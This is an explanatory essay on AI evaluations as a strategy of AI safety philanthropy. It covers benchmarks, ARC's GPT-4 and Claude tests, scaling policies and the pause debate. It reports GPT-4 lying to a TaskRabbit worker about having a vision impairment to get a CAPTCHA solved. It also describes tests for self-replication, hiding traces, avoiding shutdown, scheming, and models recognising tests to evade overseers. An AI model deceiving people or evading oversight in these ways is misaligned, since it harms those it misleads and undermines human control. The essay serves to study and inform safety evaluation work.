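# Evaluations as a theory of change for AI safety philanthropy

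## What is the bet on evaluations?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence system can do or how it tends to behave. From about 2021, philanthropic funders of AI safety (the field that tries to prevent severe harm from AI) put money into these tests because they believed good measurement would make advanced AI less dangerous. They expected credible results to inform forecasts of AI progress, trigger safeguards that developers had agreed to in advance, and persuade policymakers to act. This was a bet because testing a model does not itself make it less dangerous, so any benefit depends on how people respond to the results.

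The largest of these funders was Open Philanthropy, which made its first AI safety grants in 2015 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

Funders call this kind of reasoning a theory of change, an account of how they expect funded work to lead, step by step, to the outcome they want. Coefficient Giving (2025) offers a simple case from public health. A 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh. This led the country's Food Safety Authority to take enforcement action, which lowered blood lead levels by roughly 30%, according to a follow-up study. AI safety funders can't measure their outcome this way, because they want to lower the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Coefficient Giving accepts that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single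 grants is less useful for such goals, and its staff rely more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. Anyone judging the bet on evaluations likewise has to examine the steps between the funded work and the outcome.

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, two of the funder's leaders, sort its AI grants into visibility, safeguards and capacity, and put evaluations under visibility. They write that tests can identify a risk, but safeguards are needed to "actually mitigate" it.

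### A test and its grading

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, built *RE-Bench* to measure how well AI agents do the work of a machine-learning engineer. (An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line, that takes many steps on its own.) In one of the benchmark's seven tasks, the agent gets a working program for a graphics processor, known as a kernel, and has to make it faster. A script times the result, and faster versions score higher. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, METR's Neev Parikh discussed other tasks, which are scored on a model's prediction error or on how often its answers win a comparison.

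A score like this is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison, so METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Of these, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat METR's own strong reference solution. With a total of two hours per task, the best AI agents in 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. The experts improved more with extra time, however, and narrowly overtook the agents when both had longer.

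METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) explains why people worried about catastrophe time kernels. Fast kernels are a bottleneck in AI development, and if AI systems automate AI research, progress could outrun society's ability to adapt. Many developers' safety policies refer to the ability to automate AI research. Automatic grading is quick and reusable, but no script can easily judge whether documentation is well written. METR (2025) warned that automatic scores may overstate models' usefulness in real work if models do best at tasks a script can grade.

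A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks. A capability evaluation is the whole process around it, which in Coefficient Giving's usage includes the test conditions, the grading and how evaluators report results. The distinction matters because the same model can score quite differently on the same benchmark, depending on the tools and prompts it gets.

Developers run many of these evaluations on their own models. Governments run others, chiefly through the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, as do third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Companies and governments mostly pay for their own teams. Philanthropy has funded things like public benchmarks and public data, which companies have less reason to produce. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists examples including Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks from Percy Liang's group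 at Stanford; LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark; and Epoch AI, a group that publishes data on AI trends. The British and American institutes used both donor-funded benchmarks when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment.

### Can it, or would it?

Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something, such as break into a server. Tests of behaviour or alignment examine whether it would do so against its instructions, and whether it refuses harmful requests, deceives its users, or pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Evaluators often call such tendencies "propensities".

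The bet was at first on measuring capability. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmark proposals sought tests of how competently an agent performs when it does not refuse a request. It excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, along with tests of their alignment, values, ethics or fairness. There is a good case for starting with capability, because a model that cannot help build a weapon will not do so even if it is misaligned, and people who disagree about an AI's goals can still agree on whether a program ran faster.

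The boundary has since become less clear. Apollo Research started in 2023 with a focus on deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. In 2025, Open Philanthropy called for tests of abilities that could undermine human oversight, including scheming, and Berger and Oehlsen list evaluations for scheming and sabotage alongside those for cyberoffence and biology. Still, the commitments and thresholds that the funders hoped to inform mostly concerned what models can do.

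### Three routes from a score to lower risk

"Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, and in 2023 experts' timelines differed widely. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) described some experts who expected AI to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within decades, and others who expected it to have a modest impact before hitting fundamental limits. In the timelines route, researchers first build a test hard enough that current systems mostly fail it. As new models' scores rise or stall, experts from both camps revise their forecasts based on the same scores, and their views move closer together. Policymakers can then match safety and security requirements to the level of danger experts agree on, and society gets some warning before very capable systems arrive.

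The route through safeguards can work even if the experts never agree. It depends on an if-then commitment, which is a promise that if a model shows capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with delay if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

1. The developer names a capability threshold. In Karnofsky's example, the model can coach a malicious person without relevant expertise to a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.
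2. The developer promises that it will deploy a model with this ability only where determined users reliably fail to extract such help. It will also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them.
3. Evaluators test for the ability. They cannot ask novices to make a real weapon, so they use substitutes, most often questions about chemistry and biology that are strictly easier than the task they fear. A model that does badly on these is probably well short of the threshold.
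4. If the results suggest that the threshold is near, the developer puts the safeguards in place. Acting on "near" leaves a margin for error.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, deployment waits, and further development probably does too.

Risk falls only in the last two steps. Everything before them is preparation.

Evaluations can persuade people by demonstrating a danger, which matters most when those people can compel others to act. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes how this might happen. Evaluators show that a model has, for example, superhuman hacking ability, and developers, officials and the public start to take seriously a danger that had seemed abstract. Officials then propose rules that mandate safety measures or slow AI progress, and the rules apply even to companies that would never have acted voluntarily. Apollo Research added that auditors'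 recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety.

These routes can support one another. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary if-then commitments would serve as prototypes for regulation, and he did not expect them to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long. The staff member who announced Open Philanthropy's 2025 call made a similar point when a commenter dismissed developers' safety frameworks as "safety-washing" (work presented as safety progress that does little to reduce risk). The staff member replied that AI companies were not the main audience for evaluation results and that voluntary frameworks should not govern deployment decisions in the long term.

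### Why the plan suited a divided field

That announcement, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, lists three reasons for the work. First, governance needs evaluations, because an if-then commitment is useless if nobody can tell whether the "if" has come true. Second, disputes about capability underlie disputes about risk, since people who doubt that humans could lose control of AI often doubt that AI systems will become effective agents with long-term plans. Third, society needs to know what the most advanced models can and cannot currently do, and many important abilities had no good test at the time.

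Open Philanthropy had already funded a study that bears on the claim that disputes about capabilities underlie disputes about risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it to argue for eight weeks. Afterwards, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Yet both groups saw a roughly 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Progress in many commonly discussed capabilities would have moved neither side much, but a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown would have mattered to both. The study therefore supports the funder's claim only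 in part, because only a few capability tests bear on the dispute about risk.

Open Philanthropy also had a practical reason to favour a plan that did not depend on winning the argument. It deliberately funded people who disagreed with it and with each other. One group of grantees found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop pathogens, while another, at RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, was also a grantee, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter. Even experts' own forecasts were hard to reconcile. The 2025 call cites a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median date of 2048 for automating all tasks, but 2120 for automating all occupations.

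An example with invented numbers shows why a conditional plan can appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Suppose that testing a model costs 5 units, and that safeguards, required only if the model crosses the threshold, cost 100. One expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will cross it, and so expects the plan to cost 85. Another puts the chance at 2% and expects the plan to cost 7. If a rule required the safeguards regardless, both would expect to pay 100, and the sceptic would fight the rule. With no rule, the worried expert would expect a dangerous model to be released without safeguards. Both can tolerate the conditional plan, and a funder can back it without deciding which of them is right.

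The arithmetic assumes that the test works. If the test might miss the dangerous ability, the disagreement is no longer about when the ability will arrive but about whether anyone will detect it. Karnofsky conceded in his Carnegie Endowment primer that evaluators will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that some people who consider the risk huge and imminent will find no version of the framework cautious enough. The funder also no longer relies only on plans that suit every forecast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), most of its AI teams still hedge across timelines, but a separate team now plans for transformative AI within the next few years.

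### What would count as the bet paying off

Coefficient Giving's 2023 call contains a usable standard for timelines. High scores should make a sceptical expert much more open to the possibility of extreme capabilities, and low scores should make a worried expert less worried for the time being. Rising scores alone do not meet this standard, because the tests also have to bring experts' forecasts closer together. That is hard to show when the same experts also use the products every day. It would be unfair to expect the forecasts to converge by much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, learning the answer to one of the best questions participants could find, about METR's future findings, would on average have narrowed the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by some 5%. That average covers every way the question might resolve, so a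 dramatic result could narrow the gap more.

On the safeguards route, success means that a test result led a developer to add protection or to delay when it would otherwise have done neither, and that the protection worked. The threshold must be set before the result is known, and the safeguard must be in place before the exposure to risk. If a developer relaxes a threshold as its models approach it, the route has failed, even if every test was accurate. A correct finding that a model is nowhere near the threshold also counts in favour of the bet, because it spares the developer unnecessary safeguards or delay. In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched a timetable as an example and not a forecast. Under that timetable, whose dates have now arrived, voluntary commitments would spread over one to two years, formal standards and third-party audits would then gain weight, and practices might be mature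 enough for regulation "as soon as two or so years from now".

The persuasion route succeeds when evaluation evidence contributes to a binding rule, the rule requires mitigation from developers who had not volunteered it, and those developers comply. Ministers quoting a benchmark or a government setting up a testing institute may be steps towards this, but neither is enough, and nor is a law that requires only more testing.

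## How did evaluations become a central AI safety strategy between 2021 and 2023?

In 2021 researchers already tested language models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but they had very few tests for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) reported that such tests were still rare two years later. By the end of 2023, however, tests for dangerous capabilities were part of one developer's formal policy, an international summit's declaration and the largest AI safety funder's plans.

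The early case for such tests was partly that governments needed their own information about AI. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments build the capacity to measure and monitor AI systems themselves. Another argument was that developers do not always know what abilities their language models pick up during training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for just as long.

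### The evaluations project at ARC

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Beth Barnes, who had also worked on alignment at OpenAI, ran a new evaluations project at ARC. She reported to Christiano, and Karnofsky advised her.

By September 2022 the Alignment Research Center was advertising for a researcher and a web developer for the project. According to the notice, the team wanted to understand what danger from misaligned AI would look like and how far off it was, and to develop metrics that developers could make commitments around. For example, a developer might promise not to train a larger model after reaching capability threshold X until it had reached alignment threshold Y. The team expected some benefits even without such promises.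 Tests of current models would help predict timelines, and a demonstration of a model doing something "competent and scary" might correct people who underestimated AI. Funders later relied on all three of these routes, which were in the plan from the start.

The team began by asking what a model would have to do to gain power, given how closely people watched AI systems at the time. A model might, for example, copy its own weights by hacking or by manipulating staff, earn money through work or crime, and rent servers to run more copies of itself. The team broke such paths into subtasks and wrote software, known as scaffolding, that let a language model attempt them. Scripts ran the model's outputs as computer commands or passed them to other copies of the model as subtasks. The model could also propose several next actions and choose the best.

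Barnes's team hoped either to find a clear barrier that stopped current models or to produce a frightening demonstration of a model succeeding. It reasoned that people should see AI systems attempt a takeover "while they still can't succeed". The notice also warned applicants that nobody was sure the project was on the right track.

### GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to probe it for flaws. More than 50 took part. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how ARC, which had early access, connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this agent, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a language-model provider, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust.

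They also gave it narrower tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the server it was using, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

In the TaskRabbit test, which became famous, GPT-4 messaged a worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

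GPT-4 came up with the lie about eyesight on its own, but it did not think of the whole scheme. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that ARC's researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone.

ARC found the early versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, but it could not conclude that the released model was safe in this respect. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task), and fine-tuning might have changed the result. It also had no access to the version OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, two areas where weakness had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI's report says that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, before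 ARC had done this.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also ran the evaluation on Anthropic's Claude before its wider release. On 1 August 2023 Barnes announced ARC's fuller report, which covered four agents built from GPT-4 and Claude and tested on 12 tasks. The easiest task was retrieving information from a file system, and one of the hardest was carrying out a complete phishing attack. In one phishing attempt, an agent built on GPT-4 researched a volunteer target online and wrote a reasonable email, but made an unconvincing web page. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the evaluators warned that their tests could not rule out agents self-replicating in the near future.

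Neither developer had published a rule for what it would do if its model passed, so these tests could not trigger any agreed safeguard. They were closer to practice, and ARC had described testing before deployment in its hiring notice as "a warm-up to stronger commitments".

The tests changed what people expected developers to look for. In July 2023, seven AI companies voluntarily committed to the White House that they would consider, among other things, whether models could copy themselves. The evaluations team, by then known as ARC Evals, later claimed in a job notice, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, that its work was the reason people now took such tests for granted. The claim is plausible, since ARC Evals had tested both GPT-4 and Claude for this ability, though it was recruiting and so had an interest in saying so.

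### A general scheme and a second evaluator

In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues set out how the whole industry might use such tests. The 21 authors included staff of three competitors, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning. They listed nine capabilities that could contribute to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some, such as cyberoffence and weapons acquisition, are useful to attackers. Others, such as the ability to recognise a test, would help a misaligned system evade its overseers.

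Under the paper's strict rule of thumb, a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. The developer cannot excuse a dangerous ability by saying that the model seems well behaved. It would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment before deploying the model.

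Testing would also begin well before deployment. Developers would study smaller models to forecast what a planned training run might produce, then test the new model at regular intervals during training. Sufficiently worrying results would justify delaying or pausing the run. In a mature system, developers might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator to go ahead with a risky run. In its notice a year earlier, ARC had mentioned only commitments by developers.

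The paper also acknowledged that external auditing was underdeveloped and that tests for alignment would be harder to build than tests for capability, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only while being tested. It called evaluation necessary but "not sufficient", and warned that misplaced trust in results could lead developers to deploy risky models.

Apollo Research, led by Marius Hobbhahn, announced itself in the same month and focused on models that fake good behaviour. It hoped that evaluations would help alignment research directly. Without good tests, a developer might learn that a powerful system was misaligned only when it caused an accident, so its first attempt at alignment would have to work. If tests could catch misaligned systems during training, alignment would become more like an ordinary engineering problem, in which researchers could try a technique,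 see whether it made the model less deceptive, and try again.

Apollo Research also had two reasons for doing this work outside the companies. Even in a well-meaning company, an employee who audits colleagues may go easy on them to avoid slowing them down. Outside auditors also see several developers' work, while company staff typically see only their employer's. Both reasons depend on tests being able to detect deception, and Apollo Research acknowledged that behavioural tests give no guarantee of safety. It planned to supplement them with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

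### Tests become policy

Two events in September 2023 connected the tests to explicit promises. On 19 September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind, and credited ARC Evals with helping to develop it. A week later ARC Evals published a post explaining that such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improve. ARC also announced that month that its evaluations team would become an independent organisation, and the team took the name METR in December.

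Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own precautions. It promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not yet take the precautions that a model's level required. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for instance, access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. Experts working with prompt engineers would also have to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the deployed model. The policy did not yet define ASL-4, but Anthropic committed to defining it before training a model at ASL-3.

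The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand, it had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and its guidance listed "responsible capability scaling" among the practices it wanted to see. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that gave developers of the most capable models a particular responsibility for safety, including through testing and evaluations. A small team had set out the idea of such evaluations in a job advertisement the year before. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test models itself.

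### Why the plan appealed

Much of the appeal of a conditional plan was that it required little of people who doubted the danger. Karnofsky hoped it would therefore attract a much wider coalition than an immediate pause could, and that this would make it easier to pass well-designed and well-enforced regulation. He thought the best regulation would be very hard to get right, so he wanted company policies to serve as prototypes.

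Supporters of scaling policies also argued that companies would find the strictest conditions easier to accept because these would bind only future models, and companies give up possible future profits more readily than current ones. They added that governments are fairly good at taking a standard that most of an industry already accepts and requiring the rest to follow it. They considered the gaps in Anthropic's policy tolerable because an early success would make it easier to ask for more.

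The work also suited the people available to do it. The Alignment Research Center asked applicants for strong programming skills and said that most of the coding would be fairly straightforward. It also gave them a "pretty clear and direct story" about how the job related to existential risk. Many people worried about AI could write software, and probably fewer could draft a bill or run a public campaign.

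Evaluators also needed developers' cooperation. ARC could test GPT-4 before release only because OpenAI gave it access, and it depended on OpenAI for fine-tuning and the final version. A group publicly demanding that OpenAI stop would probably have had more trouble getting this access. This dependence gave evaluators a reason to ask for less than they might have wanted.

### The case for slowing down at once

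Other people in the field thought the time for conditional agreements had passed. In March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training more powerful systems. Others wanted to persuade policymakers that progress was already too fast and to press for direct limits, such as a cap on the computing power a company could use to train a model.

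Karnofsky supported scaling policies, but he agreed with some of this. In October 2023 he wrote that there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI arriving within a few years, and that the world was not ready for it. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if such AI arrived relatively soon on something like the current trajectory. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI more capable, building more of the most useful chips, and researching more efficient algorithms.

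Karnofsky doubted that campaigning would produce such a pause. He worried that a partial pause might cover only some countries, and research would move to others. It might also ban large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Loopholes might cause cautious developers to drop out while reckless ones raced ahead. He still thought that a US moratorium passed by Congress would probably be good if it had broad public support and was intended to last until scientists could bound the risks. He expected a pause by executive order to do harm if the next president was likely to reverse it. He held both opinions with little confidence. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

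Critics responded that scaling policies put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because the policies let a developer continue until a test showed danger. The critics wanted developers to stop until they could show that continuing was safe. They also wanted an outside body to judge the evidence, because a company that decides when to end its own pause faces the same competitive pressure that made it hurry. Some objected to the name "responsible scaling" because it seemed to assume that scaling would go on.

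Critics also complained that the promises were vague. Anthropic's policy described in some detail what it would require at ASL-3, but it was vague about what would happen beyond that level. The policy also made an exception for an emergency in which a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe.

Supporters of scaling policies thought calls for a pause were vaguer than their own proposals. They argued that anyone who wanted a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. Some campaigners rejected this argument because they thought developers should stop building larger systems now and the terms for restarting could be settled later.

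This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about political attention. Public concern had risen quickly in 2023, and critics feared that governments looking for something to announce would settle for a weak measure and then lose interest. Karnofsky thought it more likely that governments would treat company policies as a minimum and build on them if the public wanted strict rules. If the public did not, he thought any conditional pause in industry standards would be a gain. There was little evidence in 2023 to decide between these predictions.

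ARC's tests of GPT-4 provided some evidence on the burden of proof. ARC found no sign that the model could replicate itself, but could not reach a reliable judgement about the version that OpenAI released. A rule that lets a developer continue until a test finds danger requires more reliable tests than these.

### Which came first, the tests or the promises?

Participants still disagree about whether the emphasis on evaluations came before the idea of if-then commitments. In a 2026 exchange, Karnofsky said that it did, and that evaluations attracted more resources at almost every point. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs forums and venues for people working on AI safety, replied that evaluations became fashionable to work on at about the same time as scaling policies. He recalled that the case for scaling policies had been central to many conversations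 with people considering joining METR or Apollo Research, and to assessments of grants to both. The order affects how much of the spending on evaluations should be judged by what became of the commitments.

The documents support part of each account. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was building evaluations a year before any developer published a scaling policy, as it must have been for Karnofsky's account to be right, and Habryka accepts this. But conditional commitments were already one of the project's stated goals in 2022, when ARC gave its example of thresholds X and Y in a hiring thread that ran from May to September. Barnes believes that METR's broad theory of change has stayed much the same, though she acknowledges that she may once have emphasized conditional commitments more.

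Habryka's claim about the surge is harder to check because it concerns people's motives for joining and funding these organisations, and neither man gave yearly figures for staff or funding. The timing alone cannot show that scaling policies caused the surge. Interest may well have peaked in late 2023, but GPT-4 was also new then, and governments had begun to ask for tests. One funder did publish its reasons at the time, and they had little to do with commitments.

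### The November 2023 call for benchmarks

That funder, Open Philanthropy, published its call in the month of the Bletchley summit. Ajeya Cotra largely drafted it. Open Philanthropy offered grants of roughly $300,000 to $3 million for benchmarks that measured how close AI agents were to doing consequential work in the real world, and it had awarded $25 million through the call by the time applications closed in July 2024. The call disclosed that Cotra was married to Christiano, at whose organisation METR had begun.

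Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not settle the debate about where AI was heading. Most tested how accurately a chatbot answered self-contained questions, while the worrying forecasts concerned agents that pursue open-ended goals. Some of the few benchmarks for agents used video games or text adventures, whose relation to real work is debatable. Most of the others used small errands, such as looking up a fact on the web, and even a perfect score on these would not show how close an agent was to replacing a professional. A 2022 forecasting tournament had already illustrated the problem, because sceptical and worried experts made the same predictions about scores on well-known tests of mathematics and general knowledge but still disagreed about the danger.

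The call therefore asked for benchmarks from which researchers could extrapolate to three outcomes: agents replacing people in large professions, causing large-scale destruction, or greatly speeding up research, especially on AI itself. It set out three criteria for a good benchmark, the "three Cs".

Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. People who want to seem happy may tell an interviewer that they are satisfied with their lives, so their answers can be a poor measure of well-being. A high score at chess can likewise be a poor predictor of an agent's effect on the economy. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks taken from real professions, with as few artificial simplifications as possible.

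The hardest tasks also had to be consequential, so that researchers with very different views would agree that success mattered. Open Philanthropy's example was a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to ask an AI system to make a million dollars. Open Philanthropy did not expect most applicants to propose tasks that ambitious, but it generally looked for at least one that would take an expert in a common, well-paid occupation several hours or more, along with easier tasks.

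To get these qualities, the funder would accept benchmarks that were expensive to run, needed human graders, gave different results on different runs or had only 10 or 20 tasks. WebArena, an existing benchmark for web agents, had 812 tasks, such as finding the cafés closest to a university library.

The remaining criterion was a continuous scale, on which scores would rise gradually as models improved. Applicants might achieve this by giving partial credit, including tasks of varying difficulty, or recording how often a human had to help. Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not know how to guarantee a gradual rise. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from under 10% to over 50%. Such benchmarks give little warning, because scores barely rise until models have largely acquired the ability being tested.

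## What must be true for a test result to reduce risk?

In Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment example of a model that helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon, the test is only a small part of the commitment. Someone has to decide which danger to look for before the test, and someone has to respond after it.

### From a threat to a threshold

The commitment starts from a threat model, an account of who could cause harm with an AI system and how. Karnofsky writes that a person with the right training could produce certain weapons on a modest budget, and might be able to talk a novice through the work by exchanging pictures and video. Few people have that training, and very few of them want to use it this way. A model as good as a human expert would give every user such an adviser, which would greatly increase the number of people capable of an attack. Karnofsky acknowledges that experts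 dispute how easy biological weapons are to make, and that tight controls on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might stop even a well-advised attacker.

Karnofsky turns this account into something evaluators can look for by defining a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire. He describes the attacker as someone who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. These details matter because a model might give enough help to a doctoral student in virology long before it could give enough to this person.

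Only some dangerous abilities warrant a threshold. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for abilities that, without safeguards, carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. To qualify, an ability should also require safeguards that are hard to build, since developers can adopt easy ones as soon as a danger looks plausible. The damage these safeguards are expected to prevent should exceed their expense plus the benefits people lose while a useful model is delayed. Large-scale fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their defences after early incidents, before the losses grew too large.

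### The test and its margin

Ideally, evaluators would give determined novices access to the model and count how many made and released a weapon, compared with a control group. Nobody can run that experiment. Participants can safely work with a harmless substitute that poses similar laboratory problems, but this is slow and expensive. Evaluators can also have a human expert play a future AI system and advise novices over chat. The transcripts show where novices get stuck and when advice helps them, and evaluators can turn those moments into quick questions for a model.

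Such easy questions can reassure people about a weak model, but a good score on them is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. For stronger models, Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one, the model would guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could still show that it was harmless, and he argued that developers should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

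Models also improve between tests, so the alarm has to go off early. Anthropic's original policy, which Karnofsky quotes, measured progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase and aimed to set its alarms at one-sixth of the level it feared. A model that fell just short of the alarm in one test would have four times the effective compute by the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 before the feared level. That margin lets training continue while evaluators finish their work.

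The margin works only if evaluators can predict how dangerous abilities grow with effective compute. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, objects that nobody has a method for predicting how large the gap between a warning sign and the dangerous ability will be, or whether there will be one. The warning sign and the ability might appear together if they share a cause.

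Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a formula that shows why the alarm must come early. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and give the tests a sensitivity r at each point on it. If a model has in fact reached level L, the chance that the tests reveal it to be past a threshold T is

1 − exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from T to L.

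When the model crosses the threshold, L equals T, so the integral and the chance of detection are both zero. The chance rises as the model moves further past the threshold and, if r is constant, reaches 70% at a distance of about 1.2/r. More sensitive tests shorten the delay, but the warning from a test aimed exactly at the dangerous level will still come late.

### Safeguards and delay

Karnofsky's commitment requires both training the model to refuse dangerous requests and securing its weights, because neither safeguard is enough alone. A thief who has the weights can train the refusals away, and securing the weights doesn't help if an ordinary customer can get dangerous advice by wording a request cleverly. Testers check the refusals by trying to extract the advice, and certify the safeguard only if they can't. Security is harder to certify, since one weak practice can undo all the others.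 A developer that publishes its weights gives up both safeguards. Karnofsky saw a case for barring open release above the threshold, but left the question undecided because open models also have large benefits.

In Karnofsky's example, a developer whose safeguards are not ready should not deploy the model or even store it. A company that only postpones a release still has the dangerous model on its servers, so METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats halting deployment and halting development as separate commitments. Early policies differed in how firmly they committed companies to stopping. Anthropic committed to a pause, while Google DeepMind reserved the option to "implement additional protocols" instead, such as more precise warning tests.

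A commitment can also reduce risk before a model reaches the threshold. A company that expects to reach a threshold in two years has to start work on security now if it wants to avoid a pause. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster for this reason. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) described a similar effect at other companies, where managers who had seen safety work as good publicity came to see that it might one day delay their next model. Painter runs METR's policy team, which helps companies write these policies, so he is not a neutral source. The effect depends on managers believing that the company would pause.

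### Where the chain can break

For a test result to reduce risk through such a commitment, five conditions have to hold:

- The test detects the capability in time.
- Someone with power over the model sees the result.
- That person is bound or willing to act on it.
- A safeguard exists that works.
- Rivals do not cancel the gain.

Evaluators have more influence over whether a danger is detected in time than over the other conditions, though they cannot guarantee it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) suggests treating a positive result as the latest point at which developers must act, because a model may have become dangerous before anyone could show it.

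A result is more likely to reach the right person if evaluators know from the start who that is. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting with the decision the result will inform, such as whether to deploy a model that might help ordinary programmers attack critical infrastructure. Evaluators then work out the threat, the abilities it requires and the threshold. Anthropic's early policy sent results promptly to its board. Outside the company, results can go unread. Painter worried that developers would publish detailed evaluations without a community of outside experts to check whether the tests supported the conclusions. A company can say its tests explore what a model can do without ever claiming to have found the model's limits.

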